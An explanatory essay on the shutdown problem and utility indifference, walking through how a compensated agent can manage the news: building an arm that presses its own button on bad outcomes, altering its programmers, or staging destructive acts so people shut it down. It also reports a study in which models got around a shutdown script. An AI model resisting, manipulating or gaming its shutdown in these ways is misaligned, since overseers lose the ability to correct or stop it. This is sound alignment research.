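# How an agent made indifferent to shutdown can profit by managing the news

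## The shutdown button and the payment meant to make an agent indifferent to it

Utility indifference is a method for designing an artificial agent that does not care whether anyone presses its shutdown button. When someone presses the button, the method adds a payment to the agent's score to make up for what the agent would otherwise have expected to earn. Shutdown then doesn't lower the agent's expected score, so the agent has no reason to interfere with the button. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) proposed a first version. Most later work discusses the version in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which uses "corrigible" to describe an agent that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. However, an agent can exploit the payment to raise its own expected score by arranging for the button to be pressed when things go badly.

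### Why an agent would guard its button

The agents in this literature maximise expected utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without an umbrella is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry in any weather, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

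Changing the three numbers to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the ranking of the outcomes the same, but leaving the umbrella now yields 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice flips. The gaps between utilities therefore matter, not just their order. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number never changes a choice. Neither does adding the same constant to all of them, which is the fact the payment relies on.

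An agent that maximises expected utility usually has a reason to keep its shutdown button unpressed, even without a survival instinct. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gave the example of a chess robot. It can play no more chess once someone turns it off, so being off is a terrible outcome by its own standard. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, makes the same argument about an agent that produces paperclips. Adding a shutdown routine to the agent's code without changing its goal does not help, because an agent that can edit its own code and understands how the routine will affect future paperclip production has a reason to delete the routine.

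How far this generalises is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying switched on might serve one goal while hurting the rest. He also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the study he examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the script between 88% and 95% of the time. But a team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply.

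These are fair objections to a sweeping claim about all advanced AI, but they matter less for the payment, which is meant for one kind of agent. That agent maximises a fixed, possibly mistaken, utility function, and it has an incentive to avoid shutdown because it would score lower on that function afterwards. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that satisfy a few harmless-looking assumptions. The theorems suggest that such an agent will often interfere with its button, either to stop people from pressing it or to get it pressed, and will give up other things it values to do so.

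### Three steps and five requirements

Soares and colleagues strip the situation down to three steps.

1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes one observation, o. Some of the possible observations count as the button having gone down, and Press is the set of those.
3. The agent takes a second action, a2.

Press is a set of observations rather than a single signal because an observation can contain information besides the state of the button. For each first action a1, the agent assigns a probability to each observation o that might follow. It plans backwards, working out the best second action a2 for each pair of a1 and o, then picking the a1 with the highest expected utility, written E[U; a1], where the semicolon means "supposing the agent does a1".

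Two utility functions go into the design. The normal utility function, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want. It may be wrong, and that is the reason for having a button at all. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues simply assume that the programmers have a good U_S, and they admit that the assumption is unrealistic. Suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building when the press comes. Should it drop the controls of its heavy machinery at once, with people standing nearby? Should it take down what it has built, which could keep parts of it running for days? They set those questions aside and ask how to join U_N and U_S into a single function U that meets five requirements:

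1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. U gives the agent a reason to build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In every other respect the agent maximises U_N.

The third requirement matters even though a machine that turns itself off seems harmless. If an agent would score well from having the button pressed but cannot reach it, its best plan may be to do something alarming so that the programmers press it.

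*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still measures its own proposal against these five criteria. Thornley uses a shorter version, in which the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

### Why a fixed reward for shutting down goes wrong

The obvious way to join the two functions is to score the agent by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is. If U_S assigns a fixed utility to shutting down after a press and a lower utility to carrying on, the agent will obey the button. Its behavior before any press depends on how large that fixed utility is.

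Suppose an agent runs a factory. If it does its work normally, there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the button, and it earns 100 on U_N if they don't. It has two other options, each of which reduces output by 5 points. It can jam the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%, or alarm the programmers, which raises the chance to 90%. The last three columns give the expected utility of each option for three sizes of the shutdown reward.

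| First action | Chance of a press | U_N without a press | Reward of 20 | Reward of 100 | Reward of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 50% | 100 | 60 | 100 | 140 |
| Jam the button | 10% | 95 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 103.5 |
| Alarm the programmers | 90% | 95 | 27.5 | 99.5 | 171.5 |

With a reward of 20, working yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, while jamming the button yields 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, so the agent jams it. With a reward of 180, the agent alarms the programmers. It keeps working only at the middle reward. Soares and colleagues prove that both failures are general. If an agent can give up some utility to make a press less likely, it will do so when the reward is low enough. If it can give up some utility to make a press more likely, it will do so when the reward is high enough.

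The reward can differ somewhat from 100, which is what the agent can earn without a press. In the factory, tampering loses the agent 5 points, so any reward between 88.75 and 101.25 keeps it at work. If tampering lost it only 1 point, the safe range would shrink to between 97.75 and 100.25. The smaller the loss from tampering, the closer the reward has to be to 100.

The same point applies beyond buttons, and *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates it with casino bets. A gambler has an even chance of winning $100 or $10, an average of $55. He should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if it raises his chance of winning that prize to 75%, because his average winnings rise to $70. But if a coin toss decides between two boxes that each hold $100, he should not give up even a cent to bias the coin.

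The reward has to change with the agent's prospects. A fixed reward of 100 would work only if the designers knew in advance how much the agent could earn without a press, and that amount never changed. If the factory lands a huge order and the agent can now earn 300 without a press, a reward of 100 is far too low, and the agent has a reason to jam the button. If the main production line breaks down and the amount drops to 30, the same reward is far too high. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

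### The compensated utility function

Their answer, a variation on Armstrong's technique, is to recalculate the reward for every first action the agent might take:

```
U = U_N            if o is not in Press
U = U_S + f(a1)    if o is in Press

f(a1) = E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]
```

The vertical bar means "counting only the possible worlds in which". So E[U_N | not Press; a1] is the agent's average score on U_N after doing a1, over the worlds in which the button is not pressed. Averaging over a restricted set of worlds is called conditioning.

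The compensation f(a1), which the agent receives after a press, has two terms. The first is a bonus equal to the utility the agent would have expected without a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from U_S, which removes its reason to cause a press.

In the factory, suppose U_S assigns 20 to a clean shutdown and 0 to carrying on. If the agent just works, the bonus is 100 and the penalty is 20, so f is 80. The agent then gets 20 + 80 = 100 if the button is pressed, the same as if it isn't. If the agent jams the button, f is 95 − 20 = 75, and the agent gets 95 with or without a press. Alarming the programmers also yields 95 either way. The agent therefore does best by working, and the probability of a press no longer affects its choice. The size of the shutdown reward doesn't affect it either. If U_S assigned 180 to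 a clean shutdown, f would be −80 for working and the totals would not change.

Without the penalty, the design fails because the agent would alarm the programmers. With the bonus alone, working would bring 100 without a press and 120 with one, an average of 110. Alarming the programmers would bring 95 without a press and 115 with one, but because it makes a press 90% likely, the average is 113.

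The definition is not circular, even though the compensation depends on the agent's second action, that choice depends on U, and U contains the compensation. The compensation f(a1) is the same number for every a2, so it is a constant by the time the agent picks a2, and adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. After a press, the factory agent compares 20 + 80 for shutting down with 0 + 80 for carrying on, and it shuts down. By Theorem 3 of the 2015 paper, an agent that observes a press picks its second action exactly as a maximiser of U_S would, which satisfies the first requirement.

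An agent that runs for more than three steps needs a separate bonus and penalty for every partial history of actions and observations. The principle is the same, but there is much more to calculate.

### Why the chance of a press drops out

The factory figures are an instance of a general result, and its proof takes only a few lines. Begin by splitting the expected utility of a first action into the case without a press and the case with one:

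```
E[U; a1] = P(not Press; a1) × E[U | not Press; a1]
         + P(Press; a1)     × E[U | Press; a1]
```

Without a press, U is simply U_N:

```
E[U | not Press; a1] = E[U_N | not Press; a1]
```

With a press, U is U_S plus the compensation. Write the compensation out in full and the two U_S terms cancel:

```
E[U | Press; a1] = E[U_S | Press; a1] + f(a1)
                 = E[U_S | Press; a1]
                   + E[U_N | not Press; a1] − E[U_S | Press; a1]
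                 = E[U_N | not Press; a1]
```

Both cases have the same value, and their probabilities add up to 1. Therefore:

```
E[U; a1] = E[U_N | not Press; a1]
```

For the argument to work, pressing and not pressing the button must both be possible after every first action, because an average over an empty set of worlds is undefined. Carey and Everitt (2023) explicitly assume this in *Human Control* when they prove their own guarantee for the method.

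It follows that, of any two first actions, the agent picks the one with the higher expected U_N in the worlds where the button isn't pressed (Theorem 4). In other words, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it believed that the button wouldn't be pressed, and if it isn't pressed, the agent carries on as a maximiser of U_N (Theorem 5). Carey and Everitt, who model the problem with causal diagrams, similarly describe the agent as in effect assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur. Nalisnick's university lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, go through the same cancellation.

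Suppose an attendant at the casino asks a gambler to split $100 between a red box and a blue box. A coin toss will decide which box he gets, but the attendant promises to adjust the blue box first so that it matches the red one. The gambler should put all $100 in the red box and ignore the coin, even though he knows it may give him the blue one. Similarly, the compensated agent can have accurate beliefs about how likely a press is and still choose its first action as though the likelihood were zero.

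The result contains neither U_S nor the probability of a press. The formula therefore fails the fourth requirement, because the agent will not give up any U_N to ensure that the successors it builds can be shut down. This defect is separate from the loophole. The agent also will not give up any U_N merely to change the probability of a press, as the formula intends. For example, the factory agent would turn down a device that cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10% but lowers output by a hundredth of a point, because it would compare 99.99 with 100.

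## The coin toss and the arm that presses the button: the original statement of the problem

The compensated agent won't sacrifice anything merely to change how often its shutdown button is pressed. But it will make sacrifices to change which events coincide with a press, and this lets it exploit its compensation. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss in section 4.2 of their 2015 paper.

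### Watching the coin or building the arm

In the example, each observation has two parts, the state of the button and the result of a fair coin toss. Press contains the two of the four possible observations in which the button is down. U_N depends only on the coin and is 10 on heads and 0 on tails. As its first action, the agent can either watch the coin or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

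The agent ranks first actions by their average U_N over the worlds where the button isn't pressed. If it just watches, the lack of a press is no evidence about the coin, so half of those worlds are heads worlds. If it builds the arm, the button is pressed in every tails world, so the average includes only heads worlds.

```
watch:  E[U_N | not Press; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
arm:    E[U_N | not Press; arm]   = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0     = 10
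```

The agent therefore builds the arm.

The extra 5 points come from the compensation. Suppose U_S assigns 3 to a clean shutdown. With the arm in place, the bonus is 10, the penalty is 3, and the compensation is 7. When the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button, and the agent shuts down and collects 3 + 7 = 10.

| Coin | Chance | U_N | Agent's score if it watches | Agent's score with the arm |
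|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tails | 50% | 0 | 0 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The figures for watching assume that nobody presses the button. If the programmers sometimes press it for reasons unrelated to the coin, the agent gets 5 after a press, and its average is still 5.

The true average of U_N is 5 whether or not the agent builds the arm, because the coin is still fair and tails is still worth nothing by the measure the programmers wrote down. The agent knows that tails is as likely as heads, and it correctly predicts that it will score 10 on tails, so its score no longer matches U_N.

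This is called managing the news, which means acting so that a favourable fact becomes more likely given some condition (here, heads given no press) without making the fact itself more likely. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it against evidential decision theory.

The flaw is easy to miss. In the comments under *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), Soares, who posted as So8res, admits that he and his co-authors took a little while to notice it. A commenter called lackofcheese proposed a new utility function that still had the problem, then explained that they hadn't quite realised that the agent gains by shifting observations between Press and the rest.

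*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* retells the problem as a casino game with a weaker exploit. An attendant tosses a coin and hides it under a cloth. He puts $100 in a blue box if the coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails, then puts $50, the blue box's average, in a red box. The gambler gets the blue box unless someone presses a button in the next five minutes, in which case he gets the red one. Then the attendant lifts the cloth. The gambler presses the button on tails and takes $50, and on heads he stops anyone from pressing it and takes $100, so he averages $75.

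The attendant in this game fixes the payment at $50, whereas the 2015 formula recalculates it for every first action. If the gambler committed in advance to pressing on tails, the formula would average the blue box's value over only the worlds where the coin lands heads. It would then raise the amount in the red box to $100, and he would get $100 whether the coin landed heads or tails. If the agent always got 5 after a press, the arm would be worth 7.5 to it, so the remaining 2.5 comes from the arm's effect on the payment.

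### What the agent will give up for the arm

The less likely heads is, the more the agent gains from the arm. If heads has a probability of only 0.01, watching is worth 0.1, but the arm is still worth 10 because the coin lands heads in all of the few worlds where the button isn't pressed.

In the paper, building the arm does not lower U_N, but the agent would accept a loss to build it. Suppose that building it lowers U_N by the same amount however the coin lands. With a fair coin, the agent will accept any loss up to 5. If the loss is 4, the agent's expected score rises from 5 to 6 while the true average of U_N drops from 5 to 1. With a 1% chance of heads, it will accept a loss of up to 9.9, and if the loss is 9, the true average drops from 0.1 to −8.9. Soares and colleagues concede that their formula meets even the fifth requirement, that the agent should otherwise maximise U_N, in an undesirable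 way.

The arm also distorts the agent's choice of projects. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure 9 and a gamble that yields 10 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise. Without an arm, it takes the sure 9. If it can attach an arm that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 10 and chooses it over the sure 9, although the gamble yields only 0.1 on average.

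When there are more than two outcomes, the agent scores highest if the button is pressed in every outcome except the best one. Suppose U_N is the number rolled on a die, which averages 3.5. An arm that presses the button on a one raises the agent's score to 4, since the numbers from two to six average 4. An arm that presses on a one or a two raises it to 4.5. The best arm presses on everything except a six, and the agent then scores 6 and shuts itself down five times out of six.

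A lottery is an extreme case. The agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses the button unless the ticket wins. Suppose the ticket costs 1 and has a one in ten million chance of paying a million. It loses 0.9 on average, so an ordinary maximiser of U_N wouldn't buy it. With the device, the button stays unpressed only if the ticket wins, so the agent values the plan at 999,999. It buys the ticket, almost certainly loses, and shuts down. Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, calls this an infinite improbability drive, after the spaceship engine in Douglas Adams's novels. The agent acts as though it could make any event happen, however unlikely, as long as it can arrange for the button to be pressed otherwise.

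Arbital describes the same trick in a design that has no compensation. That agent gives the worlds without a press a fixed weight, say 75%, and the worlds with a press the other 25%, whatever the real probabilities are. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, which is very bad according to U_N. The agent takes control of the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. It then acts as though it had cut the chance of a hit to 25%. If it instead committed to pressing the button if and only if its lottery ticket lost, it would act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. The 2015 agent in effect gives the worlds without a press a weight of 100%, so it would act as though the asteroid were certain to miss.

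### Why correlation matters and frequency doesn't

The agent's gain has a simple formula. Count Press as 1 in a world with a press and 0 in a world without one. The covariance of U_N and Press is then

```
Cov(U_N, Press) = E[U_N × Press] − E[U_N] × P(Press)
```

It is negative if presses tend to come when U_N is low, positive if they tend to come when U_N is high, and zero if the two are unrelated.

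Now hold the first action fixed. To get the average of U_N over the worlds without a press, take the overall average, subtract the part that comes from worlds with a press, and divide by the probability of the worlds that remain:

```
E[U_N | not Press] = (E[U_N] − E[U_N × Press]) / P(not Press)
```

By the definition of covariance, E[U_N × Press] equals E[U_N] × P(Press) + Cov(U_N, Press). Substituting that gives

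```
E[U_N | not Press]
   = (E[U_N] × (1 − P(Press)) − Cov(U_N, Press)) / P(not Press)
   = E[U_N] − Cov(U_N, Press) / P(not Press)
```

and therefore

```
E[U_N | not Press] − E[U_N] = −Cov(U_N, Press) / P(not Press)
```

The left side is the gap between the agent's expected score and the true average of U_N. In the coin example, U_N is 0 whenever the arm presses the button, so E[U_N × Press] is 0. The covariance is 0 − 5 × 0.5 = −2.5, and dividing its magnitude by 0.5 gives a gain of 5. If the probability of heads is 0.01, the covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.99 = −0.099, and dividing its magnitude by 0.01 gives a gain of 9.9. Both gains match the earlier figures.

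The algebra holds for any U_N, but the gap measures a spurious gain only if U_N doesn't depend on the press or on the agent's second action, a2. In the factory example, the button works by stopping production, so U_N is lower in the worlds with a press and the covariance is negative even though the agent isn't managing the news. In the coin toss, the press has no effect on the coin, so the whole gap comes from the agent's choice of when the button goes down.

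Comparing three devices that each press the button half the time separates the effect of correlation from that of frequency. The true average of U_N is 5 with all three.

| The device presses the button when | Chance of a press | Covariance | Agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a second, unrelated coin lands tails | 50% | 0 | 5 |
| the coin lands tails | 50% | −2.5 | 10 |
| the coin lands heads | 50% | +2.5 | 0 |

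A device that pressed the button 99% of the time for reasons unrelated to the coin would also leave the agent's score at 5. The formula divides by P(not Press), so pressing more often can only magnify a covariance that already exists.

The agent doesn't need to build anything. Suppose it can choose between two projects that each have an even chance of earning 10 or nothing. If the first one fails, nobody notices. If the second one fails, an alarm goes off and the programmers press the button 80% of the time. With the second project, the button goes unpressed in 60% of worlds, and the project succeeds in five-sixths of those, so the agent values it at 8.33, compared with 5 for the first. It will pick the project whose failure sets off the alarm even if that project earns somewhat less.

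This is why Theorem 4, the indifference result, doesn't rule out the arm. The theorem rules out only actions that lower the average U_N in the worlds without a press, and the arm raises that average from 5 to 10. When Soares and colleagues first defined the manipulation they wanted to prevent, they noted that many manipulative actions may not take that form. Carey and Everitt go too far when they write that utility-indifferent agents lack an incentive to control the shutdown instruction, because such agents can still gain by controlling which events bring it about.

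### Indifference and sensible betting

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that part of the trouble goes beyond this one formula. It starts from two conditions on an agent that is supposed to be indifferent to some event, such as a press:

- **Weak indifference.** If action A has a higher expected utility than action B in the worlds with the event, and also in the worlds without it, the agent prefers A.
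- **Sane pure bets.** If A and B make the event equally likely, and A has the higher expected utility overall, the agent prefers A.

Choosing the arm doesn't violate weak indifference. The arm does better than watching in worlds where the button isn't pressed (10 against 5) and worse in worlds where it is (0 against 5), so the condition doesn't apply. Thornley (2025) discusses a similar gap in a newer design, whose agents may treat surviving a shutdown they resisted as evidence of their own power.

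The arm leads the agent to violate the condition on bets. Suppose using the arm lowers U_N by 1, while another device doesn't lower U_N and presses the button when an unrelated coin lands tails. Both make a press 50% likely. U_N averages 4 with the arm and 5 with the other device, yet the agent values the arm at 9 and the other device at 5.

The proof shows that no agent can always meet both conditions unless its preferences are circular. Northland and Southland are at war, and the agent is supposed to be indifferent to who wins. It can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is good at persuading kings to surrender, so whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he is visiting.

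Suppose the agent plans to send the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland, which is worth 0.1. By the condition on bets, it should switch the bet to Southland, which is worth 0.8 and leaves the odds of the war unchanged. By weak indifference, it should then send him to Southland instead, because that saves the fee whoever wins. But now Southland will probably lose, so the agent should switch the bet to Northland and then send the courier there to save the fee, which returns it to its original plan.

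An indifferent agent therefore has to bet badly at least some of the time, and the 2015 agent bets very badly. In the proof's example, a bet creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if someone does. An agent built to make paperclips would accept this bet even if a press were almost certain. The proof leaves open the possibility that agents could violate one of the conditions in limited, harmless ways.

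One reader disputes that the condition on bets is desirable. Suppose an AI is meant to raise human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If both plans leave almost no chance that the button will be pressed and the virus scores higher on U_N, the condition favors the virus. This is a good objection to treating the condition as a complete test of safety, but it doesn't justify the arm, which improves only the agent's score.

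### Good news, altered programmers and destructive commitments

By building the arm, the agent violates the third requirement, that it should have no reason to press its own button or get someone else to press it. The same incentive also violates the second requirement, that it should have no reason to prevent a press. Suppose someone has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. If the agent leaves the arm in place, the button goes unpressed only on tails, so the agent's expected score is 0. If it removes the arm, its expected score rises to 5. It will therefore give up as much as 5 points of score to remove an arm that shuts it down after good news.

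This looks harmless with a coin and a toy arm, but much less so when a group of people decides whether to press the button. U_N may be mistaken, and an outcome with a high U_N score could be exactly what the programmers want to stop. Suppose the agent usually scores 100 but has a 10% chance of scoring 1,000 in a way that would horrify the programmers and make them press the button, though only after the 1,000 has counted towards U_N. The true average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 190, but the agent's expected score is only 100 because it counts only the worlds without a press.

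If the agent could alter the programmers so that they no longer objected to the windfall, its expected score would rise to 190, so it would give up as much as 90 points to do that. Soares and colleagues also conclude that an agent has an incentive to "modify the programmers" if it foresees a shutdown after what it regards as very good news. This breaks the second requirement in the situation the button is meant for.

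Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference assumes that any first action with the highest average U_N in the worlds without a press will leave the person vigilant. They call a person vigilant if the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, shutting the agent down has a higher expected utility for them than letting it continue. An agent that gains by making its programmers less willing to press the button can easily violate this assumption.

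Bad news creates a different danger if the agent can't reach its own button. The agent may commit itself to doing something destructive after every setback, so that people press the button for it. In the three-step model it has to set this up with its first action, because the press comes before the second. Suppose it builds a machine that wrecks a warehouse if the coin lands tails, which lowers U_N by 100, and the programmers are certain to press the button when they see the damage. All the damage falls in worlds where they press the button, which the agent leaves out of its average. The plan is worth 10 to the agent, as much as the arm, although the true average of U_N is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. A U_S that penalised the damage wouldn't deter the agent, because the compensation would cancel the penalty.

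The plan beats watching the coin only if the programmers press the button after more than about 95% of the wrecks. If they press it after 90%, the remaining wrecks happen in worlds where the button isn't pressed, which lowers the agent's expected score to 0. If they press it after 99%, the plan is worth about 8.9. The agent therefore has a reason to choose something so alarming that people will almost certainly press the button, which again breaks the third requirement.

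## Why the incentive comes from conditioning

The agent builds the arm because of the formula for its compensation, and would do so even if it never mistook evidence for a cause. Its behavior can look as though it comes from that mistake, because an unpressed button would be a sign of heads and the agent acts as if keeping the button unpressed would make the coin land heads. Philosophers have argued about this kind of confusion since the 1960s, and Soares and colleagues took the phrase "managing the news" from that debate.

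### Lewis's complaint and Newcomb's problem

Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of his 1981 article, objected to a theory of choice that Richard Jeffrey had set out in 1965. Philosophers now call it evidential decision theory. It ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. To value an act A, an evidential agent supposes it has just learned that it does A, updates its probabilities for everything else, and takes the average:

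```
V(A) = sum over all states S of P(S | A) × U(S and A)
```

This usually gives sensible results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that he is more likely to pass if he studies, which the formula takes into account.

However, one event can be evidence for another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Lewis granted that the evidential theory works well when the causal relations are right for it. When they aren't, he wrote, it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", in which the agent acts to get good news about things it can't control.

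The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* sets it on a game show. Door 1 hides either $1,000,000 or nothing, and door 2 hides $10,000. The contestant may open door 1 alone or both doors. Before the show, the producers ran her social media accounts through software that predicts whether she will open one door or both. They put the million behind door 1 only if the software predicted that she would open door 1 alone. The software is right 51% of the time.

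```
door 1 only:  0.51 × 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 0      = 510,000
both doors:   0.49 × 1,010,000 + 0.51 × 10,000 = 500,000
```

An evidential agent therefore leaves $10,000 behind. The producers have already placed the money, so opening both doors brings in $10,000 more, whatever is behind door 1.

Causal decision theory fixes this by using the plain probability P(S) in place of P(S | A) for any state S that the act A can't influence. If the contestant thinks the million is behind door 1 with probability p, she values door 1 alone at 1,000,000p and both doors at 1,000,000p + 10,000, so she opens both whatever p is.

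The evidentialist's best reply is that contestants who open one door win $510,000 on average, while those who open both win $500,000. If the software were right 99% of the time, the averages would be $990,000 and $20,000. Causal theorists answer that the game rewards irrationality. They can agree that, before the producers make their prediction, a person should cultivate a habit of opening one door, and still hold that she should open both once the money is in place.

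*Causal Decision Theory is false* directs the complaint at causal agents instead. Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. She can't change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more whether P is true or false, so a causal agent takes Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas Bet 2 would certainly have won her $1.

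Some evidentialists instead deny that, on their theory, the contestant should open only one door. Their argument, called the "tickle defence", is that she can notice which way she is leaning before she decides. Once she has taken that into account, her final choice may give her no further evidence about the software's prediction, and then she should open both doors. Gallow replies that people don't always have access to their own probabilities and desires, and may not know how these will determine their choice. He adds that someone might open a door without thinking at all. She would then have no such evidence, and leaving the prize would still be the rational choice according to the theory.

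An AI may well know its own utility function, which makes the tickle defence more plausible for it than for a person. Fallenstein and Soares devised a case with this in mind. An evidential agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher can find out whether the scandal is coming and can predict the agent's behavior. She writes to the agent to ask for $1 million only if either the scandal is coming or the agent will pay when it gets her letter, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying would mean that there is no scandal, and refusing would mean that there is one. The agent compares losing $1 million with losing $150 million, and it pays.

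The agent's payment does nothing to prevent scandals. An agent that always pays gets the letter and pays in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, and still loses $150 million in the rest, so it loses $1.596 million on average. An agent that always refuses loses only $0.6 million on average. The evidentialist can't defend paying by pointing to the winnings, because the agent that manages the news ends up poorer. If that agent knew of the scheme in advance, it would do better to block the researcher's letters, and by its own standards it should.

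### A causal agent builds the arm too

Like these evidential agents, the compensated agent averages over a restricted set of worlds, and it can change which worlds are in the set without changing the fact it cares about. But it restricts the set by conditioning on the button staying up, rather than on its own act, as an evidential agent does. The expression E[U_N | not Press; a1] puts the condition after the bar and the act after the semicolon, so an agent can treat the act in a strictly causal way and still condition on the button staying up.

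An agent that follows causal decision theory knows that the arm has no influence on the coin, so it gives heads a probability of 0.5 whether or not it builds the arm. But with the arm it scores 10 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it still values building the arm at 10 and watching at 5.

This reasoning does not assume that the arm causes heads. Building the arm does change the payment, however, by raising the bonus from 5 to 10 and ensuring that the agent collects it on tails. A causal agent cares about this change because it is an effect of the agent's own act.

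An evidential agent that maximises U_N without compensation has no reason to build the arm. Building it gives the agent no evidence about how the coin will land, so the agent values both options at 5.

| What the agent maximises | How it chooses | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| U_N | evidential | 5 | 5 |
| U_N | causal | 5 | 5 |
| U_N with compensation | evidential | 5 | 10 |
| U_N with compensation | causal | 5 | 10 |

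Changing the agent's decision theory makes no difference in either half of the table, because the conditional expectation is part of the utility function, as a term in the compensation. Every agent that maximises this function takes the compensation as given. A causal agent could open both doors on the game show and refuse to pay the researcher, but still build the arm.

The defence based on winnings doesn't justify building the arm either. Contestants who open one door do take home more money, but agents that build the arm gain only on the compensated score, not on U_N. The agents are right to expect that gain, because their designers wrote a score that rises when they manage the news.

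Soares and colleagues noted the resemblance to evidential decision theory and suggested that "some form of counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might help, but left the details to later work. Counterfactual reasoning can affect the arm only if it replaces the conditional expectation in the agent's score. Using it just to predict the effects of the agent's actions isn't enough.

### Three values for an unpressed button

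The bonus is meant to equal what the agent would have scored if nobody had pressed the button. That description has several precise meanings, and with the arm in place they give different numbers. To tell them apart, it helps to write down how each part of the example depends on the others:

```
coin   = heads or tails, each with probability 0.5
button = down if there is an arm and the coin is tails, otherwise up
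U_N    = 10 if the coin is heads, 0 if it is tails
```

**Conditioning** keeps all three lines and discards every world in which the button goes down. Only heads worlds remain, so the value is 10. The 2015 formula uses this calculation.

**Intervention** changes the second line. In the formal definition that Carey and Everitt use, an intervention replaces the rule for one variable with a constant and keeps the other rules. Here the new rule is "button = up", written do(button = up). The coin doesn't depend on the button, so heads and tails remain equally likely and the value is 5. In the tails worlds, the agent has to imagine that the arm somehow fails to press the button.

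**A counterfactual expectation** also changes the second line, but only after taking account of what has happened. Suppose the coin has landed tails and the arm has pressed the button. If the button had stayed up, the coin would still have landed tails, so U_N would have been 0.

```
conditioning:    E[U_N | button = up; arm]                   = 10
intervention:    E[U_N | do(button = up); arm]               = 5
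counterfactual:  E[U_N if button were up | coin = tails; arm] = 0
```

*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) lays out a standard procedure that covers all three. First, abduction updates the probabilities of the background conditions on the evidence. Then action overwrites the rule for the chosen variable, and prediction works out the result. Conditioning skips the action step, an intervention skips abduction, and a counterfactual uses both. In the coin example, the conditional calculation updates on the button having stayed up, while the counterfactual updates on the coin having landed tails.

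The 5 and the 0 are consistent. If the coin had landed heads, the counterfactual value would have been 10. Before the toss, the agent expects 10 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to the 5 that the intervention gives. The two calculations differ only in how much the agent knows when it makes them, but that difference greatly affects the payment. If the agent collects 5 in total whenever the coin lands tails, the arm is still worth 7.5, but if it collects 0, the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

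In ordinary English, it can be unclear which calculation someone means. After seeing tails, a person might say that if the button had stayed up, the coin would have landed heads, because the arm is reliable. That sounds reasonable, and it gives 10 again. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops a formal version of this reasoning, which keeps every mechanism intact and attributes the difference to changed starting conditions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's usual definition instead imposes the change "with minimal change of mechanisms" and leaves the past as it was. A designer who asks for "the score the agent would have had without a press" therefore has to specify that the coin stays as it landed and the arm fails to press the button. Otherwise the answer can again be 10, the number that makes the arm attractive.

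### Discarding worlds or imagining a broken arm

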